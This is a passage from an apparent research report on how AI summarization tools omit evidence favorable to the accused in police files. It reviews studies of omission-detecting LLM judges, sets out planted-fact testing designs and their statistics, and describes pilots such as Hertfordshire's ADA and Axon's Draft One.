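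aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where q is a list of numbers for the first token, kᵢ is another list, called a key, for token i, and d is the length of the lists. The sum includes only tokens that are in the text. A deleted line has no keys in the shortened copy, so attention has nothing there to pick out.

To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the explanation, but the markers also show where lines are missing and how many, which would help whatever the cause. Markers aren't a practical fix, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

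The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may fail to notice that a single alibi has been left out. Reasoning before answering raised Claude's average by only 2.7 points and Gemini's by 7.6.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do much better on this test. Tests with pictures provide some evidence that newer models still have trouble with absences. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used 452 images, each edited to remove an essential part of what it showed, and asked nine models whether the part was visible. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered correctly for 70.1% of the images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 54.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 46.9%, compared with 97.6% for people. On the unedited images, all nine models were right at least 94% of the time. The models may have been reporting what such pictures usually show, so the result is only loosely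 relevant to case files.

### Asking a judge whether anything is missing

A summary rewords its source and leaves most of it out on purpose, so comparing the two line by line doesn't help. Developers often use an LLM judge instead, which is a second language model that reads the source and the summary and looks for problems.

Fox and colleagues tested how well judges find omissions in notes that summarize medical consultations. Some consultations were simulated with actors or other role-players, and the researchers wrote the rest. Language models listed the facts in each transcript and corrected a note until it covered them, with a few exceptions. The researchers then paired these clean notes with copies that each contained one planted error. Of the 500 pairs, 298 had a fact removed from the copy and 202 had something added or altered. The main results use 495 pairs and 112 clean notes.

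One measure, paired discrimination, compares the judge's scores for the two notes in each pair:

paired discrimination = (pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the ties) / all pairs

A judge that guesses scores 0.5. In practice nobody has a perfect copy of the note to compare, so Fox and colleagues also measured how often a judge flagged a note with an omission (detection) and how often it flagged a clean one (false alarms). They tried eight designs, all using the same GPT model:

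| Judge checks for | Answer | Times asked | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omissions | Detection of omissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
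| Faithfulness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design recognized added or altered content well but omissions poorly. The design in the last row did best on omissions when it had the clean copy for comparison. On single notes, it flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of perfect ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking for a yes-or-no answer on completeness caught about 40% of the omissions but also flagged nearly a third of the perfect notes.

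The table includes three of the five remedies that Fox and colleagues tried: asking about completeness, asking for a score, and asking eight times. Each raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average.

The fourth remedy was to change the wording of the judge's prompt. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and they started with a prompt from its production system, which included the instruction "Omissions are NOT errors." With that prompt, the judge caught 16.4% of the omissions. Deleting the instruction lowered this to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. With all three versions, the judge wrongly flagged 12.1% of the perfect notes. The added instruction therefore helped, but the judge still missed about three-quarters of the omissions.

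The fifth was GEPA, a program that tries a prompt on examples and rewrites it using descriptions of the mistakes. Its rewrite of the best judge's prompt did better on the examples used to select it, but improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on new ones.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a different medical task in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. Three models judged whether chatbots' answers to patients left out anything important, and the researchers compared the verdicts with assessments based on clinicians' criteria. The judges' AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Giving the judges worked examples and more detailed scales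 mostly made them flag more answers, without making them much better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

Even when the judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, the judge had fully identified the clinicians' concern in only 24.6% of cases. In one case where it had not, a clinician thought the answer should tell a pregnant woman to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge marked the answer incomplete for lacking warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia. The percentage is approximate because a model compared the judge's concerns with the clinicians'. The same thing could easily happen with a police summary. A judge might mark Reed's summary incomplete because it lacks the shop's opening hours, and a test that checked only the judge's rating would count that as a success.

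The closest evidence from law is *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which asked 13 models yes-or-no questions based on Korean court decisions, including some about summaries of a decision. On average, the models answered 86% of the summary questions correctly when the bad summaries contained invented content, but only 60% when the bad summaries lacked something legally essential. Always giving the more common answer to the omission questions would have scored 58%. Across all four of the test's tasks, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.93 for hallucinations and 0.53 for omissions.

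The Korean Supreme Court found a mortgage contract void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. A summary of the case gave this conclusion but left out the evidence for it and the reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary. A police summary would have a similar fault if it reported an identification of Reed without the evidence for it.

Some of the smaller models answered yes to almost everything, so their acceptance of incomplete summaries means little. GPT-5.4 answered yes only about half the time, so its result is more informative. But the models had to give one-word answers, and the omission questions about summaries came from only 11 source items. Also, the question in the sample prompts is whether the summary is accurate, and a model could reasonably answer yes for an incomplete one.

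### Listing the facts first

Like a human reader, an AI model checking a summary can detect a missing fact only if it first identifies that fact. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models reviewing answer keys detected wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting how often the models reported the same kind of error in correct keys, the detection rates were 30% for additions and 9% for omissions, and the 9% could be due to chance.

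Fox and colleagues found that judges do better when they don't have to answer the open question "Is anything missing?" Their pipeline breaks it into smaller ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the rest.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
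4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This method caught 24.6% of the notes that had an omission, with 2.7% false alarms. Each flag includes the missing fact, so a reader knows what to look for.

The last step affects how many omissions are caught. On a subset of notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while flagging notes with low coverage caught 7.6%, with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact in about 38 hardly changes the total, as in the invented robbery file.

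The list accounts for about a third of the improvement in detecting omissions, and separate verdicts on each fact account for most of the rest. When an ordinary automatic judge received the list but still gave a single score for the whole note, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786.

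The second successful method used a prompt that GEPA had written in an early trial. The prompt instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It did badly at first because the judges had to answer without reasoning, so they could not follow the instruction. When reasoning was allowed, a single call caught 36.9% of the omissions with 6.2% false alarms, by majority vote over three runs. This method cost about a tenth as much as the pipeline, but it gives only a score and does not name the missing fact.

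Reasoning also raised an ordinary judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, about half the distance to the pipeline's score. With both reasoning and the fact list, an ordinary judge reached 0.699. Reasoning made almost no difference to the best prompt that Fox and colleagues wrote by hand. It also improved the detection of added and altered content, so the gap between detecting those errors and detecting omissions did not close.

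An invented example shows how much a clean result from these methods is worth. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 summaries lack an important fact, and that the rates from the medical notes apply:

| Check | Correct flags | False alarms | Omissions missed | Passed summaries that lack a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8 | 59 | 92 | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 25 | 24 | 75 | 7.9% |
| Single call with reasoning | 37 | 56 | 63 | 7.0% |

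Before any check, a summary has a 10% chance of lacking an important fact. Passing the best of these checks lowers that chance only to 7%. The checks are useful for finding some omissions, but a pass is very weak evidence that nothing is missing.

The pipeline is also bad at detecting added or altered content, which ordinary judges do well. Its paired discrimination on that content was 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single call. The pipeline scored lower because an invention doesn't reduce coverage, so anyone who used it would need a separate check for inventions.

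### A fact that survives in the wrong place

Fox and colleagues found it harder than they expected to remove a fact from a note, because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed their checks, mostly because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. They therefore also tested notes that still contained part of the fact, and notes that restated it in full elsewhere.

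| What remained of the fact | Notes | Caught by the single call |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 53.3% |
| A fragment | 86 | 27.9% |
| A restatement elsewhere | 57 | 7.0% |

The figure for restatements is about the same as the method's false-alarm rate, and the pipeline caught none of the 57. In one note, the physical examination section was missing a critical finding that the doctor's conclusions still referred to. Across the full set, the restatement was under a different heading in 90% of these pairs.

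Although such a note still contains the fact, Fox and colleagues argue that it is no longer in the section meant to record it, so a reader can find it only by reading the whole note. Suppose the witness section of a police summary omits Reed's sister, but a list of outstanding tasks at the end includes "check sister's account that Reed was at her flat until midnight." A lawyer who reads only the witness section won't learn about the alibi. This is less serious than losing the fact altogether, but still a problem in a long summary.

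Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not yet tested this. A check with a Gemini model was somewhat encouraging. Its score of 0.636 on these pairs shows that it could partly tell the notes apart, although the rule about critical facts still caught none of them.

Fragments of facts may matter more in criminal cases. If a summary keeps "Reed's sister gave a statement" but drops what she said, a loose check could count her evidence as present.

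### Real notes, and longer files

All these rates come from notes with one planted error. Fox and colleagues also ran three of their methods on 261 notes that commercial products had written. An earlier check had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no error in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no error found. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

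Some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions that the earlier check missed. But the thresholds set on artificial notes clearly didn't carry over to real ones. With a new threshold, the single call caught 32.2% with 5.2% false alarms, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for the best ordinary judge. Its main advantage on real notes was therefore fewer false alarms. When the pipeline flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it named the right fact about three-quarters of the time.

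Most of the results also depend on one family of judge models. When Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored over 0.95 on added or altered content but only 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so omissions were still much harder to detect. However, one of the two designs caught 19.9% of the omissions with only 2.1% false alarms, far better than any of the eight had done with the GPT model. Gemini can't run with reasoning switched off, so the improvement may be due to reasoning rather than to the change of model. Either way, a newer judge might do considerably better than the table of eight designs suggests.

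Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. The pipeline lists facts and checks each one, much like the method they used to build the test, which may have given it an advantage. A cruder fact-checking method with its own prompts did about as well on paired discrimination, which partly answers this concern. Fox, the lead author and a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline every time without knowing which method had given which verdict. The team has published its test data and prompts, so others can check most of the results.

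For case files, the biggest problem is likely to be making the list of facts to check. Consultation transcripts are short, and in a test on consultations that the researchers had written, a model recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had already listed. A criminal file can contain thousands of documents. The model making the list would have to select the facts that matter, just as the summarizing model does, and Belem and colleagues found that models listed a smaller share of the relevant points as the number of documents grew. If the list leaves out the sister's statement, the check won't detect that it is missing from the summary.

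Reasoning may not solve this, because no simple rule picks out every fact in a police file that could help the accused. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning almost eliminated the gap between judging answers and listing them when a simple rule defined the list, such as all the words with a double letter. For GPT-5.1, the gap in F1 scores fell from 0.259 to 0.008. When models had to write tests for computer programs from a description, without such a rule, reasoning reduced the gap for Claude Opus but didn't help GPT-5.1.

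## How to test a tool for lost favorable evidence

Researchers have tried different ways to decide what a summary should have kept. Some rank facts by their effect on a diagnosis, and others learn from summaries that doctors wrote. Two other methods don't rank facts. All four come from work on medical notes or meeting transcripts. To be useful for case files, they would have to reveal when a summary left out the statement by Daniel Reed's sister that "Danny was at mine until midnight watching the football."

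### Ranking facts by the explanations they support

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, score the omissions in a summary of a patient's history. GPT-4 does most of the work:

1. It reads the doctor's conversation with the patient and lists up to ten possible diagnoses.
2. It lists the facts in the conversation and marks those that the summary leaves out, wholly or partly.
3. It rates each fact as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
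4. It groups the facts that support each diagnosis and the facts that count against it. It then divides each group by underlying cause, so that pain and swelling in the same joint go together as signs of inflammation.
5. A fact in a subgroup of *n* facts gets 1/*n* points for uniqueness.

Each omitted fact counts for the highest score it received, and the summary's penalty is the total:

penalty = Σ max(importance, 1/n₁, 1/n₂, …)

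The uniqueness score is there because a simple rating tends to favor the most likely diagnosis. A patient's love of iceberg lettuce is normally trivial, but it gets the full point if it is the only fact that suggests a Listeria infection.

For a case file, the model would list explanations of the robbery instead of diagnoses. Five documents that place Reed at the shop would get 0.2 points each for uniqueness, while his sister's statement, the only fact against his guilt, would get 1. Repetition seems to help a fact get into a summary, so a score that gives repeated facts less weight is useful. The alibi would count even if every explanation on the list named Reed as the robber, because it contradicts them all. A gray van seen outside the shop might count for little unless the list included another robber. In one of the medical examples, a tired patient's trip to Vermont got the minimum score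 of 0.1, although it could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

Three doctors checked 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time about its importance. The agreement may be somewhat inflated, because the doctors saw GPT-4's answers to most of the questions and could leave them unchanged. The model also made some loose inferences when it classified facts as evidence against a diagnosis, the category that would include an alibi in a criminal case. For example, it counted one patient's back pain at work as evidence against fibromyalgia because fibromyalgia usually causes widespread pain.

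### Learning from past summaries

*OmitEHR*, the hospital study by Lin and colleagues, uses summaries written by clinicians, rather than a model's judgment, to determine what matters. GPT-5-mini compared every sentence in the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions with the clinician's summary and labeled whether the summary reflected it. A smaller model then learned to predict these labels. For a new admission, it ranks all the sentences and keeps the top *K*, which was 100 in the tests. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers each of these sentences, and the software reports any that are missing. This takes less than 20 seconds on average and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

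In this hospital, past practice was a better guide to which omissions mattered than a language model's judgment. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 admissions. When the ranking was based on past practice, at least one clinician confirmed 56% of the candidates as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28%. When a language model judged importance, the figures were 33% and 7%.

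Such a system might do well with an ordinary alibi. The sister's statement appears only once in Reed's file, but thousands of other files contain alibis, and if detectives usually mentioned them, the model would learn to rank them highly. Repetition need not matter much either, since the number of times a sentence recurred in the hospital notes barely predicted whether the clinician's summary reflected it.

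A standard learned from past summaries repeats their omissions. If detectives mentioned alibis in only a third of the summaries where they could have, the model would learn that an alibi probably doesn't belong in a summary. A model trained on choices like the prosecutor's in John Brady's case would learn to leave out Boblit's confession, and a summary without it would look complete.

A second problem is that the budget *K* limits how many sentences the software checks. On average, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of those that the clinician's summary reflected directly or indirectly, so the software never checked the rest. The records in that test averaged about 600 sentences. In a criminal file with 50,000, the same budget would cover 0.2% of the sentences. Raising *K* costs more and gives the reviewer more to read. Lin and colleagues measured how many of the flagged omissions were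 real, but not how many real omissions the software missed, because that would have required clinicians to read entire records.

### Checking for a fact without ranking it

*COVERAGE-TRACE* starts with a fact that somebody has already chosen. It changes that fact in the source, leaves the summary as it is, and measures how much less probable the summary becomes according to a language model:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

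Here S is the summary, X is the original source, X′ is the changed source, and ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. Suppose a tester changes an alibi in the source from "until midnight" to "until nine." A summary that gives the alibi's original time should become less probable, while the probability of a summary that omits the alibi should hardly change.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed only in whether they included a particular fact. With up to three replacements for each fact, the AUC was 0.764 to 0.825 across four models, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that only compared texts reached 0.640.

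But the score also changes when someone rewords the source without changing its meaning. With a single replacement per fact, the AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779, and subtracting the effect of paraphrases lowered it to 0.591 to 0.624. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the ranking of the two summaries. Much of what the method detects therefore seems to be wording. The method could detect that the sister's alibi was missing only if someone had already chosen the alibi for testing, and that person could look for it in the summary instead.

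Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, describe a method called EmbedKDECheck that doesn't need anyone to choose facts. It turns each word of the summary into a list of numbers, as search software does with passages, and estimates how crowded the area around any point x is:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

The xᵢ are the summary's *n* words, and K is a bell curve centered on each. The software flags any source word with a very low f, because the summary contains nothing similar. If a report mentions a hepatectomy and the absence of infection, but the summary mentions only surgery, the software flags "hepatectomy" and "infection".

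The method had an F1 score of 0.91 on French medical reports and runs on an ordinary computer. But the incomplete summaries in that test were made from reports with about half their sentences deleted, a much larger loss than one alibi. *COVERAGE-TRACE* tested an English adaptation on its own pairs and reported an AUROC of 0.501, which is about chance level. The adaptation may have been worse than the original, but Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that subtle omissions may be hard to detect.

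The method measures how unlike the summary a word is, which has little to do with the word's importance. In Reed's file, "football" might stand out, but so might a witness's remark about fish and chips. "Midnight" wouldn't stand out if the summary said that the police arrived at midnight.

### Planting facts in a file

*MED-OMIT*'s approach seems the most likely of the four to notice a rare alibi, but none of them shows whether a tool treats favorable evidence worse than other evidence. An experiment can get around the problem of choosing facts by adding known ones to a file. One possible design is:

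1. Write pairs of facts, one incriminating and one favorable, of the same length and in the same style.
2. Insert each fact into its own copy of a realistic file, at the same position and in the same number of documents.
3. Have the tool summarize each copy many times, since its output can vary from run to run.
4. Record whether each summary keeps the fact in full, keeps part of it or omits it.
5. Change one factor, such as the number of documents that contain the fact, and repeat.

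The best pairs use the same planted sentence in both copies of the file. Suppose a neighbor says, "I saw Danny on Mill Street at eleven." In one copy, the robbery took place on Mill Street at eleven, so the statement incriminates Reed. In the other, the robbery took place at eleven on Harbor Road, four miles away, so the statement gives him an alibi. Both streets should appear about equally often in each copy. Otherwise the tool may keep the sentence in the first copy just because it matches the file's topic.

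The planted fact must also fit in with the rest of the file. If it reads differently from the documents around it, the tool may include it for that reason, much as lines from Harry Potter stood out in the poems that Fu and colleagues used. A fact that accidentally contradicts the rest of the file would also distort the result. If the tool searches before it summarizes, the tester should also record whether the document with the planted fact reached the language model.

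Scoring is relatively easy because a model can check each summary for just the planted fact, much as in Fox and colleagues' fact-listing method. People should still check a sample of the model's verdicts, especially where the summary kept only part of the fact.

### Separating rarity from favorability

The planted facts can show why a tool loses favorable evidence. The next table gives the percentage of planted facts that three hypothetical tools include in their summaries, depending on whether a fact appears in five documents or only one.

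| Tool | Incriminating, five documents | Incriminating, one document | Favorable, five documents | Favorable, one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 40 | 15 |

To find the loss through rarity, compare five documents with one for the same side, and average the two differences. To find the loss through favorability, compare incriminating with favorable facts that appear in the same number of documents, and again take the average. For tool C, these are:

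rarity: ((60 − 35) + (40 − 15)) / 2 = 25 points

favorability: ((60 − 40) + (35 − 15)) / 2 = 20 points

Tool A loses 50 points through rarity and none through favorability. Tool B loses none through rarity and 40 through favorability.

Without planted facts, these tools would look the same. In the robbery file from the first section, 80% of the incriminating facts were common and all the favorable ones were rare. At the rates in the table, all three tools would have a coverage gap of −40 points on that file. However, protecting facts that appear only once would help tool A but not tool B.

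The same comparison works for other factors. A tester could put the fact at the beginning, middle or end of the file, state it firmly or hesitantly, or attribute it to a police officer or a relative of the accused. If a tool drops a relative's statement more often than an officer's, whichever side the statement helps, it will tend to lose alibis even though it isn't biased against the defense as such.

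### How many facts to plant

Suppose a vendor plants 100 favorable facts and the tool keeps them all. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A tool that keeps all 100 facts in a test could therefore still lose about one favorable fact in 33. If a police force used it on 10,000 cases a year, each with one crucial favorable fact, it could lose that fact in about 300 of them. To bring the limit down to 1%, the tool would have to keep all 299 facts in a test, and for 0.1%, all of nearly 3,000.

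Comparing two rates also takes many trials. If a tool keeps 60% of incriminating facts and 50% of favorable ones in a test with 100 of each, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is about 14 points. With 400 of each, it is about 7 points.

These figures are too optimistic if many of the facts share a file, because one long or badly organized file could cause several misses at once. Fox and colleagues handled a similar problem by treating the consultation, rather than the individual note, as the unit in their statistical tests. In the extreme case, where all the facts in a file survive or disappear together, 100 facts planted in five files amount to only five trials, and a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of 45%. Summarizing one file 100 times mainly shows how consistent the tool is on that file.

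Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use similar statistics to limit how many omissions their software misses. The software flags sentences in a medical record that seem both important and missing from the summary. They set the threshold for flagging using examples with known omissions, so that on average no more than 15% of true omissions go unflagged. Meeting that limit at 95% confidence takes at least 19 example documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 5%.

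The limit held on all five document collections tested. But on the three with the longest documents, the software had to flag 62% to 72% of the source sentences, which leaves the reader with most of the original text. The limit is also an average over all omissions. If only 5% of the omissions in case files were favorable to the accused, the software could miss every one of them and still meet the 15% target. Anyone who wanted a limit for favorable evidence would have to set it separately, using examples of omitted favorable evidence.

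### Realistic files and a human baseline

The policy brief by Ogbonna and colleagues has 20 recommendations for testing language models in policing. The recommendations are based on workshop discussions rather than measured error rates, but several would improve a planted-fact test.

Workshop participants wanted tests to use data from real police systems, including unusual cases, because artificial data can be too clean. Planting facts in closed cases would keep the repetition, typing errors and irrelevant material of a real file, though the police would still have to comply with data protection law. Two surgeons did little better than chance when they tried to tell Oukelmoun and colleagues' synthetic medical reports from real ones. That suggests an artificial report can look real, but a criminal file has many authors who contradict each other, which would be harder to imitate.

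The brief also recommends comparing tools with people. A tool that keeps 60% of lone alibis would be an improvement if experienced officers given the same files and time keep 40%. Forces should decide what counts as success before they deploy a tool, and give more weight to errors that could do serious harm. For example, losing an alibi could count ten times as much as losing a minor detail, as it would with *MED-OMIT*'s ratings of 1 and 0.1.

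Ogbonna and colleagues suggest starting with less sensitive crimes, such as shoplifting, before moving on to sexual offenses. This limits the harm from early mistakes, but shoplifting files are presumably short, and summaries tend to lose more as the source gets longer. A good result on shoplifting would therefore be weak evidence that the tool works on a murder inquiry with thousands of documents. A force could test the tool early on long files from closed cases without affecting anyone's prosecution. The brief also calls for testing to continue after deployment, which would help catch changes when a vendor updates the model.

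### Who decides what is favorable

In a planted-fact test, the person who writes the facts knows which side each one helps. That works for an alibi, but many facts look favorable only after the defense explains its case. A statement that the robber held the knife in his left hand looks neutral until someone points out that Reed is right-handed. The tool may summarize the file before the police have interviewed Reed or before he has a lawyer.

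The model that labeled facts for Cho and colleagues worked from court opinions, which usually describe the defense's arguments, but a police file may not. A model that helps list the favorable facts may also miss gaps in the list. In the answer-key test by Chen and colleagues, the largest model recovered 37.5% of the deleted answers, while two smaller ones recovered 10% to 15%. However, the largest model also proposed an average of 5.5 additions to keys that were already complete.

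Closed cases offer a partial solution. After a trial or a successful appeal, the defense's case is known, so lawyers can mark the facts in the original file that turned out to matter. The tool should then receive only the file as it stood when the police would have summarized it. This tests whether the tool keeps facts whose importance nobody had yet explained. The test works less well for guilty pleas, because the defense may never have set out its case, and it can't include evidence that nobody ever noticed.

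For other files, testers could check each fact against several common defenses, such as mistaken identity, alibi, self-defense and lack of intent, and label it favorable if it helped any of them. This would include some facts that turn out not to matter, but for a test of omissions that is probably better than leaving out a defense.

People will disagree about the labels. In the short consultation notes that Bedi and colleagues studied, 6.7% of omissions went unflagged according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to another's. Clear written criteria can help. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models that graded the importance of medical details without criteria agreed barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.177, where 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, kappa was 0.662, although that comparison used a different pair of models and covered more details.

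In their brief, Ogbonna and colleagues recommend a mix of evaluators, including experienced officers, prosecutors, other lawyers, independent experts and people from affected communities. They suggest that outsiders could build the test while the police supply the sensitive data. They don't single out defense lawyers, but defense lawyers are the most used to reading a police file for what helps the accused. Defense lawyers and prosecutors should label the facts separately, and testers should report the tool's coverage under each set of labels. An average of the two would hide the problem if a tool did well by the prosecutors' labels and badly by the defense lawyers'.

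## What is known from tools in use and from human reviewers

No police force or government department appears to have published a planted-fact test of a tool it uses. Their evaluations mostly cover time saved, writing quality and what users thought. A pilot in real work can also check for errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI tool to help write 7,545 notes during two months of 2024, and checked 356 of them for four kinds of error, including accidental omissions.

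### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

The invented description of a woman with brown hair came from a tool called ADA, which Hertfordshire Constabulary tried out on video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. ADA transcribes the audio and drafts a witness statement within two or three minutes. The officer edits the draft, and the witness then reads and signs it.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, interviewed staff, ran statements through grammar and style checkers, and looked at the force's figures on time. They did not count omissions. Interviewees said omissions were common, but only three of the officers interviewed had used the tool. The trial had also paused, so the statements studied came from test transcripts and a few closed cases.

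The officers said that in complicated cases the draft sometimes lacked evidence on points the prosecution has to prove. One officer said it also included every person the victim had mentioned, such as a new partner with no part in the offense.

The evaluation prints extracts from two statements based on the same interview, one by ADA and one written without it, with the details disguised. They differ on several points:

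| Detail | ADA's version | Officer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the assault | A Sunday morning | Sunday, February 18, 2024 |
| What he did to her neck | Tried to strangle her | Put his hands around it but didn't squeeze |
| How long it lasted | Not given | A few seconds |
| What started it | She had locked her phone | She said she was leaving and refused him money |
| Her emergency call on another day | He took the phone and ended the call | He knocked the phone out of her hand |

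Walley and Glasspoole-Bird comment on the dates and the phone, but the second and third rows may matter more for the accused. ADA's version leaves out that he didn't squeeze and that he let go after a few seconds, which make the assault sound less serious. It does say that he stopped of his own accord, which helps him a little. The officer's version also leaves things out, such as an earlier threat of suicide. The evaluation doesn't include the interview, so readers can't tell which details the woman gave in it and which the officer learned some other way. One pair of statements also can't show a pattern.

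ADA works only from sound, so if an officer sees a bruise and nobody mentions it aloud, the draft won't include it. Some officers asked victims to list their injuries, one preferred to work them into a question ("I can see you've got a bruise"), and others typed what they had seen into the draft afterwards.

One officer who normally took three or four pages of notes took less than a page with ADA running. Several officers liked giving the victim their full attention, but shorter notes leave less to check the draft against. Officers could go back to the recording, though that would use up the time the tool is supposed to save. The force's figures already suggested that ADA added about 18.5 minutes of work per incident.

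Walley and Glasspoole-Bird say the biggest risk is subtle errors and omissions that officers are unlikely to spot when short of time. One good safeguard is that the witness reads the statement. The woman in the example was there and knows whether he squeezed, although she may have little reason to insist on a detail that helps him. A summary of a whole case file has no such reader, because nobody witnessed everything in it.

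All of this concerns the first version of ADA. A second version was ready for trials when the evaluation came out, and it may well be better.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

In pilots during 2024, the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, used a language model to summarize transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to the ministry's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists reviewed every summary before any decision-maker used it, and they removed 9% for being inaccurate or lacking information.

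The evaluation gives a single figure for both faults, so the share with omissions could be anywhere from near zero to the full 9%. It also doesn't define what counted as missing. Technical specialists may not have known which details decide an asylum claim, so the true share could be higher.

A sample of decisions made with the tool was of similar quality to a sample made without it. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty, so the comparison doesn't show how faulty summaries would affect decisions. Of the 26 users who answered the survey, 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries had no references to the transcript, so a user who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for its source.

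In April 2026, a written question to the Home Office asked how it would keep summaries with missing information from reaching caseworkers. The minister answered that the tool is only an aid and that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a claim (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). If they do, an omission from the summary should do little harm. However, people using the tool got through the transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. They may have been faster because they knew what to look for, since users described the summary as a refresher, but they may also have read less. The pilot relied on users' own reports and didn't separate the two effects.

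A legal opinion quoted by EIN, an immigration law website, describes the tool as a filter on the evidence, because it gives decision-makers newly written text instead of an index to the original. That seems fair if the summary affects how closely they read the transcript.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

Draft One, made by the American company Axon, turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft incident report. It prompts the officer to check details and add information before submitting the report.

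The audio doesn't include everything the camera recorded. Suppose officers take Daniel Reed to the shopkeeper, one of them asks "Is that him?" and the shopkeeper shakes his head. The audio contains the question but not the answer. The report will include this favorable fact only if the officer remembers it and types it in.

Adams and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test whether Draft One saved time. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird report that the trial found no significant saving. Adams and colleagues also cite an internal Axon study that found little difference in completeness between reports written with and without the software, but this is weak evidence because Axon was studying its own product. Even a reliable finding of equal completeness wouldn't show whether the missing facts were favorable to the defense.

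Axon has also tried to make sure officers read what they sign. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that one of the company's products inserts deliberate errors into reports. The memo suggests this may have limited effect because the errors are unlike those AI tends to make. The inserted errors are also visible on the page, so an officer could correct every one and still not notice a missing fact. Comparing reports with the video would be a better test for omissions. Police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a monthly audit of this kind, but the memo gives no results.

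Keeping the first draft would help show whether the software or the officer left something out. Police in Hertfordshire had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement, while American rules on keeping drafts vary by state.

Essex Police were also testing Draft One in June 2026, according to the Essex *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2026). The test covered only material from officers, not statements from victims or witnesses.

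Draft One and ADA each work from a single recording. There is even less public evidence on tools that summarize a whole investigation file, and no evaluation of these tools appears to report how much they leave out.

### Search software at the Serious Fraud Office

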